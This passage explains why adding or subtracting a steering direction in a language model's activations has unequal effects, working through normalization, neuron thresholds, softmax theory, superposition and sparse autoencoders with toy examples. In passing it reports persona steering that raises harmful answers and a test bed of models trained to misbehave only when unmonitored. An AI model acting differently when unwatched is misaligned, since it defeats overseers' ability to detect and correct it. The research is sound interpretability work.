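Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured where the default state lies and then steered in both directions. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Along the direction in which the roles varied most, the default assistant was 3% of the range from one end. Along each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

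The steering direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the roles. The test prompts assigned the model a persona likely to give harmful answers. Without steering, 65 to 89% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. Steering toward the assistant greatly reduced this rate, while steering away raised it only slightly.

The baselines were so high that the rate could rise by at most 12 to 35 points, and this ceiling may explain much of the large difference. The prompts had also already asked the model to leave its default persona, so the experiment shows that the model is easy to push back toward its default. This resembles the language result more than the refusal result.

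Lu and colleagues also tested 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally play while still describing themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three models claim to be someone else more often, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

Although the default is near the edge of the role averages, the activations themselves can go further. To keep models near the default persona, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping:

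h' = h − min(h·u − τ, 0) u

Capping raises any component below τ to τ and leaves higher ones alone, so it is a one-sided affine edit. The chosen τ was close to the average component of default responses. Many individual responses lay beyond it on the assistant side, so the model's activations could still move in that direction even if its behavior had little left to change. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

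The default state can also shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related change in features that separate the detached assistant from immersed role-play. When users expressed strong emotions, the immersed state sometimes appeared without an assigned role. Gemma-3-4B entered it immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. The same coefficient can therefore be applied to different starting components at different points in a conversation, so an asymmetry measured on short, neutral prompts may not hold in a long or emotional conversation.

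## How later layers respond to a shift

A model's default state can produce an asymmetry only if the readout is nonlinear. With a linear readout, adding a direction would raise the behavior as much as subtracting it would lower it, whatever the starting point. The nonlinear steps are normalization, the neurons, the attention weights, and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. These steps differ in whether adding or subtracting the direction has the larger effect.

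### Normalization

Before each block of a layer reads the residual stream, and again before the model computes its logits, most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length. The most common method divides the activation h by its length |h| and multiplies by constants. What a later layer reads along the behavior direction is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between h and u:

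normalized component = x / √(x² + p²)

Here x is the component along u and p is the length of the rest of the activation. In the toy example, p is 10, the default component is 2, and v has length 6.

| Edit | Component | Length | Normalized component | Rest, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Addition of v | 8 | 12.8 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Subtraction of v | −4 | 10.8 | −0.37 | 0.93 |

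Both edits move the activation by 6 units, but addition raises the normalized component by 0.43 while subtraction lowers it by 0.57. Addition leaves the activation longer than subtraction does, so rescaling undoes more of the change. The two changes would be equal if the default component were 0, and addition would cause the larger one if it were −2. After normalization, the larger change therefore comes from the edit that first moves the component toward zero.

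The normalized component stays between −1 and 1 for any coefficient, so from a default of 0.20, addition can raise it by at most 0.80 and subtraction can lower it by at most 1.20.

The last column shows that adding v has the side effect of shrinking the rest of the activation by about a fifth, while subtracting v shrinks it by only 5%. The rest of the activation includes the information the model has computed about the prompt, so adding v weakens that information more.

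The activation's length also affects how much later layers can change its direction. Each layer takes a normalized copy of the activation as input, which limits the size of its output, but it adds that output to the unnormalized activation. An output of length 3 at right angles to the activation turns it by 16° after subtraction and by 13° after addition, so later layers have slightly less influence on its direction after addition.

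### Neurons with thresholds

Each layer also has a feed-forward block, a set of neurons that process one token position at a time. The simplest kind of neuron outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises linearly. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 5 and its input is the component itself. At the component's default of 2, the neuron outputs 0. Addition moves the component to 8, so the output rises to 3. Subtraction moves the component to −4, and the output stays at 0.

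From any starting point, adding the direction changes the output of a neuron like this by at least as much as subtracting it does. Other neurons respond to the direction with the opposite sign, and a neuron's output can either increase or decrease the behavior. The table gives the effects on the behavior score for four possible neurons, assuming each unit of output changes the score by 1 point.

| Neuron fires when the component is | It writes | Gain from addition | Loss from subtraction |
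|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | for the behavior | 3 | 0 |
| above 5 | against the behavior | −3 | 0 |
| below −1 | for the behavior | 0 | −3 |
| below −1 | against the behavior | 0 | 3 |

The first and third neurons respond more strongly to addition, and the other two to subtraction. Thresholds therefore explain a stronger effect of addition only if the first and third kinds outweigh the other two.

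In a real layer, normalization comes before the neurons, so the two effects combine. In the next table, the threshold applies to the normalized component, which is 0.20 by default, 0.62 after addition and −0.37 after subtraction.

| Threshold | Default output | After addition | After subtraction | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −0.23 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
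| −0.50 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With a high threshold, the neuron responds only to addition. With a low threshold, it stays active under both edits, and normalization makes subtraction the stronger one. At a threshold of −0.23, the two effects cancel. So knowing that later layers are nonlinear isn't enough to predict whether addition or subtraction will be stronger, even for a single neuron whose output promotes the behavior.

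Many current models, including the four in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), use neurons that multiply two separate readings of the activation, one of which acts as a gate. If steering changes both readings while the gate is open, their product contains a term proportional to c². That term is the same for c and −c, so it adds to the even part of the response.

### Attention

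An attention head computes a weight for each earlier position, then uses those weights to sum the value vectors from those positions. The second step is linear. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that steering contributes a vector to each head's output through this step, and that this vector doesn't depend on the input, apart from positive scaling factors from normalization.

Subtracting the direction therefore makes the head write the opposite vector, apart from those factors. In the toy example, normalization divides the contribution by 12.8 after addition and by 10.8 after subtraction, so the contribution is 19% larger after subtraction.

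The weights are less symmetric. A head scores each position with the dot product of a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at the position it might attend to. If steering changes the query q by a and the key k by b, the score changes by

a·k + q·b + a·b

The first two terms change sign with the coefficient, but a·b does not. If researchers edit every position, a·b is roughly the same everywhere and has little effect on the attention weights. If they edit only the positions after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues did, a·b can shift attention toward or away from those positions, in the same direction for both signs.

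### From logits to probabilities

The last step is the softmax. Taimeskhanov and colleagues isolate it in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their model has no layers, attention or normalization. It stores one vector for each context in its training data and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits. The theory rests on these assumptions:

- each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept;
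- a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other context;
- the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrast set. Steering with coefficient c then changes the token's probability from p(z) to

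p(z) e^(cM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(cM(z′))

Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(cM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under the assumptions, M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens is steered toward joy. "Ecstatic" has M = 2, "glad" has M = 1, "the" has M = 0 and "gloomy" has M = −1. The first two tokens belong to the target concept.

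| Coefficient | "ecstatic" | "glad" | "the" | "gloomy" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| −2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| −1 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 54.8% | 42.5% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 22.4% | 64.1% | 6.7% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |

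The total probability of joy words rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "glad" rises to about a third and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it. A strong push in either direction lowers the probability of ordinary, unrelated words such as "the".

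For the concept as a whole, the theory gives

probability = ½ [1 + tanh((r + ν(c)) / 2)]

where r is the baseline in log-odds and ν(c) is the change in log-odds that steering causes. The slope of ν is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the others, weighted by their current probabilities.

In the example, a coefficient of 1 raises the total for joy by 19 points and a coefficient of −1 lowers it by 7. Most of this gap comes from the low baseline. In log-odds, the gain is 1.31 and the loss is 1.39, so subtraction is slightly stronger.

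The remaining gap comes from the curvature of ν. Differentiating the formula shows that, for small c, the gain minus the loss in log-odds is about

c² × (variance of M among target tokens − variance of M among other tokens)

Here the two variances are 0.09 and 0.17, which predicts a gap of −0.08, matching the figures above. Addition would be stronger if M varied more among the target tokens than among the others. So even this model, which has no later layers, can have a small asymmetry in log-odds in either direction.

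Near zero, cross-entropy rises quadratically and by about the same amount for positive and negative coefficients, but the two rises differ more at larger coefficients. In the example, coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 raise cross-entropy by 0.042 and 0.039, while 2 and −2 raise it by 0.84 and 0.60.

### Very large coefficients

For a full transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens as the coefficient grows without limit. Every later block reads a normalized activation, so its output stays bounded, while c v keeps growing. Eventually c v dominates the stream, and the final normalization removes its length. If the edit covers every position, the logits approach

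W · norm(v) for addition, and W · norm(−v) for subtraction

where W is the matrix that converts activations into logits. The prompt no longer appears in either formula, so the model produces the same distribution whatever the user asked. This is also why the cross-entropy levels off instead of rising forever.

With the most common kind of normalization, norm(−v) = −norm(v), so the ranking of the tokens reverses between the limits of adding and subtracting v. However, the probability of a behavior after subtraction needn't mirror its probability after addition, because different tokens now rank highest. Since each limit is the same for every prompt, the gap between the gain from adding and the loss from subtracting varies between prompts only because their baselines differ.

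### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. To measure how often a concept appeared, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering coefficient and had a judge model label them.

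The cross-entropy curves matched the predictions best. In all the models, they had a U-shape near zero and the predicted plateau at large coefficients. The rise and fall of individual tokens also appeared across models and concepts, including with negative coefficients. But when the researchers steered early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were less often related to the concept.

The S-shaped curve for whole concepts held more often than not, but it had several kinds of exceptions:

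- Steering early layers gave erratic curves.
- Concepts such as lying gave less clean curves than concepts such as joy.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- In some cases punctuation became the most likely token, and the text degenerated before the concept could take over.

The exception for Llama 2 matters here because several of the direct comparisons between addition and subtraction come from that family.

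Some deviations came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came largely from text with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly labeled as evil. A more precise judge prompt removed most of this early peak. An asymmetry measured at a moderate coefficient could have the same cause if the judge counts loosely related words in only one steering direction.

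These tests give stronger evidence for the curve's shape than for its symmetry. The simplified model leaves out everything between the edit and the last step, so it can't predict how much of a shift the later layers will amplify or cancel.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can partly undo an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. If later layers compensate only when something is missing, they will weaken subtraction and ablation but not addition. If they respond in proportion to any change, they will weaken addition and subtraction equally.

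Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later steps have restored 0.3. They found compensation in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It was usually incomplete but sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

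Part of the compensation comes from normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the activation, so normalization enlarges whatever remains. If the length changes from L to L′, then

change in logit = (L/L′ − 1) × old logit + (L/L′) × direct change

In the toy example, subtracting v from a component of 8 shortens the activation from 12.8 to 10.2, so L/L′ is 1.26. If a token has a logit of 4 and v contributes 1.5 of it, the logit falls by 0.86 instead of 1.5.

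Normalization also weakens the effect of addition. Adding v back lengthens the activation, so normalization shrinks everything else. For an otherwise identical token with a logit of 2.5, the logit rises by 0.69 instead of 1.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part comes from neurons that counteract an earlier component. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of this recovery. For one head in Llama 7B, the most important neuron restored at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most.

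An ablation changes a component to just one other value, so it can't reveal whether these neurons respond in proportion or switch on when something is missing. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the change continuously. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different values and measured how much later units supported the correct verdict:

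support = constant + γλ

The variable λ is 1 at the neuron's natural value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. If γ is negative, the later unit is a counterweight, which opposes the neuron less as the neuron's signal weakens.

Of the 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence that the compensation is proportional and already present before any edit. The share of counterweights may be different across the whole model, because the researchers selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

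Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the later units' changes in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The 30% estimate is a share of a head's direct effect, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Also, swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the activation the way removing a head's output does.

The responses follow a straight line only within the natural range. They level off below λ = −1, which could create an asymmetry in steering. In the toy example, if the contrast set's mean of 2 is at λ = −1 and the behavior's mean of 8 is at λ = 1, adding v to the default moves it from −1 to 1, while subtracting v moves it from −1 to −3.

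If later units respond to behavior directions in the same way, the units that pass the signal on would transmit the addition but little of the subtraction, which favors addition. Counterweights, which oppose the signal, would instead favor subtraction because they would cancel part of the addition but little of the subtraction. Ahmad and colleagues studied single neurons in one task with a one-word answer, so it is still unknown which effect is larger when researchers steer a trait in free text.

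### Promotion and suppression

Subtraction may also be weak because language models build their predictions mainly by raising the scores of good tokens, not by lowering those of bad ones. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) proposed this account of prediction in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treat the output of a feed-forward block as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Each term raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others.

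One study examined the ten largest terms in each layer of GPT-2 and compared tokens that took and kept first place with tokens that lost it. The figures are average contributions to the token's score.

| Token | Strongest push up | Average push | Strongest push down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first place and kept it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Lost first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The tokens that lost first place received almost no net push in either direction. Geva and colleagues conclude that these tokens lost first place because others overtook them.

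In the final two of GPT-2's 24 layers, by contrast, some of the largest terms strongly lowered the score of the leading token. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights, which are further evidence that models also rely on opposition.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used the promotion account to explain an experiment on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They steered individual activation coordinates, which they call atomic units, and measured accuracy on three sets of commonsense questions.

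| Questions | Unsteered | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.52% | 73.36% | 75.57% |
| COPA | 70.8% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50.91% | 53.12% | 53.28% |

Promotion scored higher on all three benchmarks, but by very uneven margins. On COPA, promotion gained 12 points and suppression gained 0.8, a difference of 56 questions out of 500. On WinoGrande, the difference is two questions out of 1,267. These promotion results come from steering feed-forward blocks. When Feng and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads, accuracy was 75.4% on COPA and 52.80% on WinoGrande, which is slightly below suppression.

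The experiment also used different units for promotion and suppression. For promotion, the researchers chose up to 100 units whose activations best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. For suppression, they chose the least important units and scaled them down. Promotion may therefore have worked better only because editing important units has more effect than editing unimportant ones.

Promotion can also change an activation much more than scaling down can. It replaces an activation x with x + αrx, where r is the share of example pairs in which the unit is higher for the correct answer. The researchers tried values of α up to 100. With r = 0.8 and α = 50, promotion multiplies the activation by 41, whereas scaling down can at most remove it. If a unit is usually higher for incorrect answers, the promotion method gives the multiplier a negative sign, so it also includes a strong form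 of suppression. A matched test would multiply the same units by 1 + a and 1 − a and compare the two changes in accuracy.

Even if models work mainly by promotion, subtraction wouldn't necessarily be weaker, because subtracting a direction raises the scores of the tokens that the direction lowers. In the four-token example, a coefficient of −2 almost eliminates joy and raises "gloomy" from 20% to 67.5%. The promotion account predicts that subtraction will have a weaker effect only if the tokens that −v promotes compete less effectively with the behavior than the tokens that v promotes compete with everything else.

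## What lies on the negative side of a direction

Subtracting a difference-of-means direction adds whatever the contrast set has more of, so the effect depends partly on the researchers' choice of contrast set. Subtracting the "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues should make text more hateful, because "Hate" is at its negative end. A vector for mathematics minus random text has no named opposite, so subtracting it moves an activation away from mathematics but not toward any other topic.

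### Opposite and neutral contrast sets

Turner's group had found that paired vectors like "Love" minus "Hate" preserved the model's abilities better than unpaired ones. An early explanation came from ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It treats an activation as a sum of features plus the offset that all activations share, which the post calls the center:

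"Love" activation = love + center

"Hate" activation = hate + center

difference = love − hate

The center cancels, which removes a part of the vector that has nothing to do with the behavior. But unless love and hate are exact opposites inside the model, the difference still contains two features. The same arithmetic gives different results for other pairs:

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
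|---|---|---|
| "Love" − average text | more love | less love |
| "Love" − "Hate" | more love, less hate | less love, more hate |
| Sports stories − stories of all kinds | more sports | less sports |
| Fantasy stories − sports stories | more fantasy, less sports | less fantasy, more sports |

To show that the center matters, ojorgensen looked up which tokens in GPT-2 XL best match the average activation on each kind of story. Fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With the center subtracted, fantasy gave "Elven" and "enchantment". Subtracting the average for stories of all kinds from the sports average gave "scoreboard" and "Wembley". In the post, ojorgensen calls this evidence anecdotal. The post's steering examples only add vectors, so the right-hand column of the table is a prediction.

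Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate opposite and random contrast sets with a vocabulary of lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Lowercase is the target and uppercase is its opposite. The opposite set contains only uppercase text, while the random set is half uppercase and half Greek.

Suppose that lowercase text continues in lowercase 60% of the time and in each of the other two alphabets 20% of the time, and that uppercase and Greek text follow the same pattern. Their formula for steered probabilities then gives these results for lowercase text:

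| Edit | Contrast set | Lowercase | Uppercase | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Addition of v | Opposite | 87.1% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Addition of v | Random | 88.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Subtraction of v | Opposite | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtraction of v | Random | 22.4% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

Subtraction lowers the share of lowercase letters by about the same amount with either contrast set, so a score for lowercase alone would hardly distinguish them. But the output with the opposite set looks exactly like a continuation of uppercase text, while the output with the random set is an even mixture of the alternatives.

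The push toward each alternative also gets weaker as the random contrast set becomes more varied. In this example, subtracting v multiplies the odds of uppercase against an unaffected token by 3 if the whole contrast set is uppercase, but by only 1.12 if a tenth of it is. Subtracting a vector made from very diverse contrast text therefore promotes almost nothing specific.

In experiments on real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts that express a concept. For the opposite set, they had it name the concept's negation and write 500 texts expressing that. For the random set, they sampled 500 texts from the model they wanted to steer, using an empty prompt.

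Subtraction can be weak even when the contrast set includes examples of the opposite behavior. Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. both used such sets, but addition was still usually stronger. For subtraction to be strong, the model also has to represent the opposite behavior along the same line. In the toy example, subtracting v from ordinary text moves the component from 2 to −4. This may be a normal value for text showing the opposite behavior if the model represents that behavior on this line. If it uses another direction, a component of −4 may not correspond to any text the model has seen.

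Subtracting a direction can also produce an opposite behavior when the contrast set contains no single opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their "calm" vector by contrasting calm with the average over all their emotions, yet subtracting the vector produced swearing and capital letters. This suggests that the model represents something like agitation as the opposite of calm.

### Unrelated features on one line

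The negative end of a direction can also hold a feature unrelated to the behavior. This can happen under superposition, where a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so features have to share space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in small networks that are trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The recovery step ends with a ReLU, which replaces any negative result with 0.

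The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single number h to store them in. One solution is to put the features at opposite ends of the line:

h = x₁ − x₂

recovered x₁ = max(h, 0)

recovered x₂ = max(−h, 0)

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. It fails only when both occur together, which seldom happens if both are rare. Subtracting 1 from h in the first row to remove x₁ gives −0.3, which the network decodes as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.3, even though x₂ was not in the input.

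Placing two features at opposite ends of a direction works well because of ReLU. If two features have directions with a positive dot product, the presence of one produces a false reading of the other. If the dot product is negative, the false reading is negative and ReLU sets it to 0, so the interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Across a wide range of feature rarity, these networks used half a dimension for each feature they represented, which means pairs of features shared a line and pointed in opposite directions. All 400 features were independent and equally important, so their content did not determine which ones were paired. In other experiments, features that never occurred together usually ended up in opposite directions. Opposites such as praise and insult are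 therefore good candidates for sharing a line, but so are any two topics that rarely appear in the same text.

In some arrangements, no single feature lies at the negative end of a direction. When features were rarer still, the networks arranged five of them in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. Subtracting one of these directions pushes toward each of the two features across from it at 81% of full strength, and away from each of its two neighbors at 31%.

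Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, enough for an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to each other. A language model may therefore rarely have to represent features as exact opposites. If so, subtracting a direction would slightly promote many features that point partly the other way.

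Opposite pairs can also mislead researchers who look for features. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), two pairs of features had cosine similarities of −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder learned a single dictionary direction for each pair. Comparing directions while ignoring sign credited the autoencoder with finding both features in a pair. But in one pair, the learned direction was active on every input that contained one feature and on none that contained the other, and ablating it had a specific effect only on the first feature.

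### Removing only the aligned contributions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, encountered this problem with Steerling-8B, a language model they had designed to be easy to interpret. Just before the output, the model rewrites its activation as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. A matrix then converts the sum into logits. Because this last step is linear, the effect of a concept on each token's logit is known exactly. It is proportional to the alignment a, the dot product of the concept's unit vector with the token's row of the matrix.

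Subtracting a concept with strength s gives

new logit = old logit − s·a

This lowers the logits of tokens with a positive alignment, as intended, but raises those of tokens with a negative alignment, like "gloomy" in the previous section. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, they promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their solution is a gate that ignores negative alignments:

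new logit = old logit − s·max(a, 0)

The table below shows the difference for four tokens with invented alignments and probabilities, at s = 2.

| Token | Alignment | Before | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | 2 | 30% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "editor" | 1 | 20% | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| "the" | 0 | 45% | 30.3% | 84.5% |
| "problem" | −1.5 | 5% | 67.5% | 9.4% |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" the most likely token, while the gate keeps "the" nine times as likely as "problem", as it was before the edit. However, the gate suppresses the two publishing words less. They keep a total probability of 6.1%, compared with 2.2% under plain subtraction, which also suppresses them by strengthening a competing token. Part of the measured drop in a behavior under plain subtraction may therefore come from unrelated tokens taking probability from the behavior's tokens.

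The gate doesn't completely remove this effect from Steerling-8B. To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues combine the gate with a plain subtraction of the concept vector from the activations in earlier layers. That subtraction can still promote tokens with a negative alignment. The publishing example shows that the problem occurs in a language model, but it covers only one concept, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

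Their rule for choosing the strength in those earlier layers also treats the two signs differently, because it limits how much adding a concept vector can directly raise any token's logit but doesn't limit subtraction. They scale each vector so that the largest such increase from adding it equals a fixed target. If alignments range from −1.5 to 2 and the target is 10, adding the vector raises the best-aligned token's logit by 10, while subtracting it raises the logit of "problem" by 7.5. If the lowest alignment were −4, the same subtraction would raise that token's logit by 20.

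### Reversed effects and identical effects

Sometimes the negative end of a direction promotes the behavior itself. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that detect a concept very well, because activations extend further along them on text with the concept than on other text. Yet adding such a direction reliably suppresses the concept, and subtracting it promotes the concept.

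Later layers could cause this reversal. The previous section described neurons that fire above a threshold and write against a behavior, and a higher component would make them suppress the behavior more. Whatever the cause, a direction that separates two sets of examples well may still have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests, and researchers can find this out only by steering with it.

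Adding and subtracting a vector can also have the same effect. In one test bed of models trained to misbehave only when unmonitored, both edits induced the same unwanted choice, so the even part was large. If a model made such a choice 0% of the time without steering and 80% of the time at coefficients of both 1 and −1, the even part would be 0.8 and the steerability slope would be zero.

This result could occur if good behavior depends on the component staying within a certain range, so that moving it past either end triggers the unwanted choice. The vector would then affect the behavior, but neither its positive nor its negative side would represent good behavior.

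### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Most sparse autoencoders can be used to list the features that a vector v adds, but not those it takes away, because they can use each dictionary direction only in a positive amount. The features they miss are the ones that subtracting v would add.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, computed a corrigibility vector for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 340 pairs of prompts and decomposed it with a publicly available autoencoder. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The vector should contain negative amounts of these features, but the autoencoder can only give them a value of 0.

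That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes every difference, however small, and features unrelated to corrigibility would split about evenly between the two sides by chance.

Feature 14004, for example, was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility and inactive on the others, so the vector has a large negative component along it. The autoencoder gave this feature a value of 0 and instead gave a large positive value to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two features have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a vector containing only −5 units of feature 14004 has a component of −5 × −0.82 = 4.1 along feature 3517. Someone reading the decomposition would conclude that adding the vector introduces feature 3517, when it actually removes feature 14004.

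Mayne and colleagues found a second problem, which also affects positive amounts. An autoencoder adds a fixed bias to each feature before computing whether it is active, and these biases suit full activations, which are much longer than steering vectors. For the corrigibility vector, the biases determined most of the result. The most active feature had a value of 95.04, but a vector of zeros gave the same feature a value of 89.06.

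Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along that top feature, and the feature's bias of 86.20 is there to cancel it. Taking the difference between two sets of activations removes this shared component, so scaling the result can't restore it.

Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the activations on each prompt and then subtracting one decomposition from the other. The autoencoder would then process only the kind of activation it was trained on, and the differences could be negative. But each difference would contain the errors of two decompositions. They left testing to future work.

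Another solution is to allow negative amounts in the autoencoder. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trained autoencoders that keep the largest values regardless of sign. One of the resulting features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A conventional autoencoder needs two features for this, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such splitting doubles the dictionary entries for every two-sided concept. The signed version also reconstructed activations more accurately at most of the settings Zhu and colleagues tested.

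But finding two concepts in one signed feature doesn't prove that the model treats them as opposites. Two unrelated features that share a line, like x₁ and x₂ above, would also fit into a single signed feature. Researchers need to look at which inputs activate each end and then steer in both directions.

### Directions trained for both signs

Training a vector for both signs should strengthen subtraction if its weakness comes from how researchers make their vectors, but should make little difference if the cause lies in the model. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a relevant training method called reference-free preference steering (RePS).

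The training data consists of instructions with two responses each, one that includes a concept (such as terms related to apple trees) and an ordinary one that doesn't. The contrast is therefore neutral. RePS adjusts the vector to increase two margins at once:

margin when adding = β₊ × (score of the concept response) − (score of the ordinary response)

margin when removing = β₋ × (score of the ordinary response) − (score of the concept response)

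Each score is the response's log-probability per token under the edited model. The weights β₊ and β₋ are at least 1. Each multiplies one response's score, and it grows when the unedited model assigns that response a much lower probability than the other. In practice this mostly increases β₊, because a model rarely mentions apple trees unprompted.

For the first margin, RePS adds the vector with a randomly chosen positive coefficient. For the second, it doesn't subtract the vector. It uses a one-sided form of ablation instead:

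h' = h − max(h·u, 0) u

In the toy example, this moves components of 8 and 2 to 0 and leaves −3 unchanged. So training for the negative sign only involves removing a positive component that is already there, never pushing one below zero.

An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), treats the signs symmetrically. It draws coefficients between −1 and 1 and swaps the preferred response when the coefficient is negative. Wu and colleagues found that BiPO was much worse than RePS even at adding concepts, scoring about 0.2 in Gemma 2 models where RePS scored 0.6 to 0.9. They suspect this is because BiPO keeps the steered model close to the original one. Training for both signs is therefore not enough to produce a good vector.

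They also compared RePS with a one-sign method, which trains the vector only to make concept responses more likely when it is added. To test suppression, they rewrote prompts to call for the concept and then applied each vector with a negative coefficient. As a baseline, they used a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. All scores run from 0 to 2, and higher is better.

| Model and layer | Adding: one-sign | Adding: RePS | Suppressing: one-sign | Suppressing: RePS | Suppressing: prompt |
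|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 1.211 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.154 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
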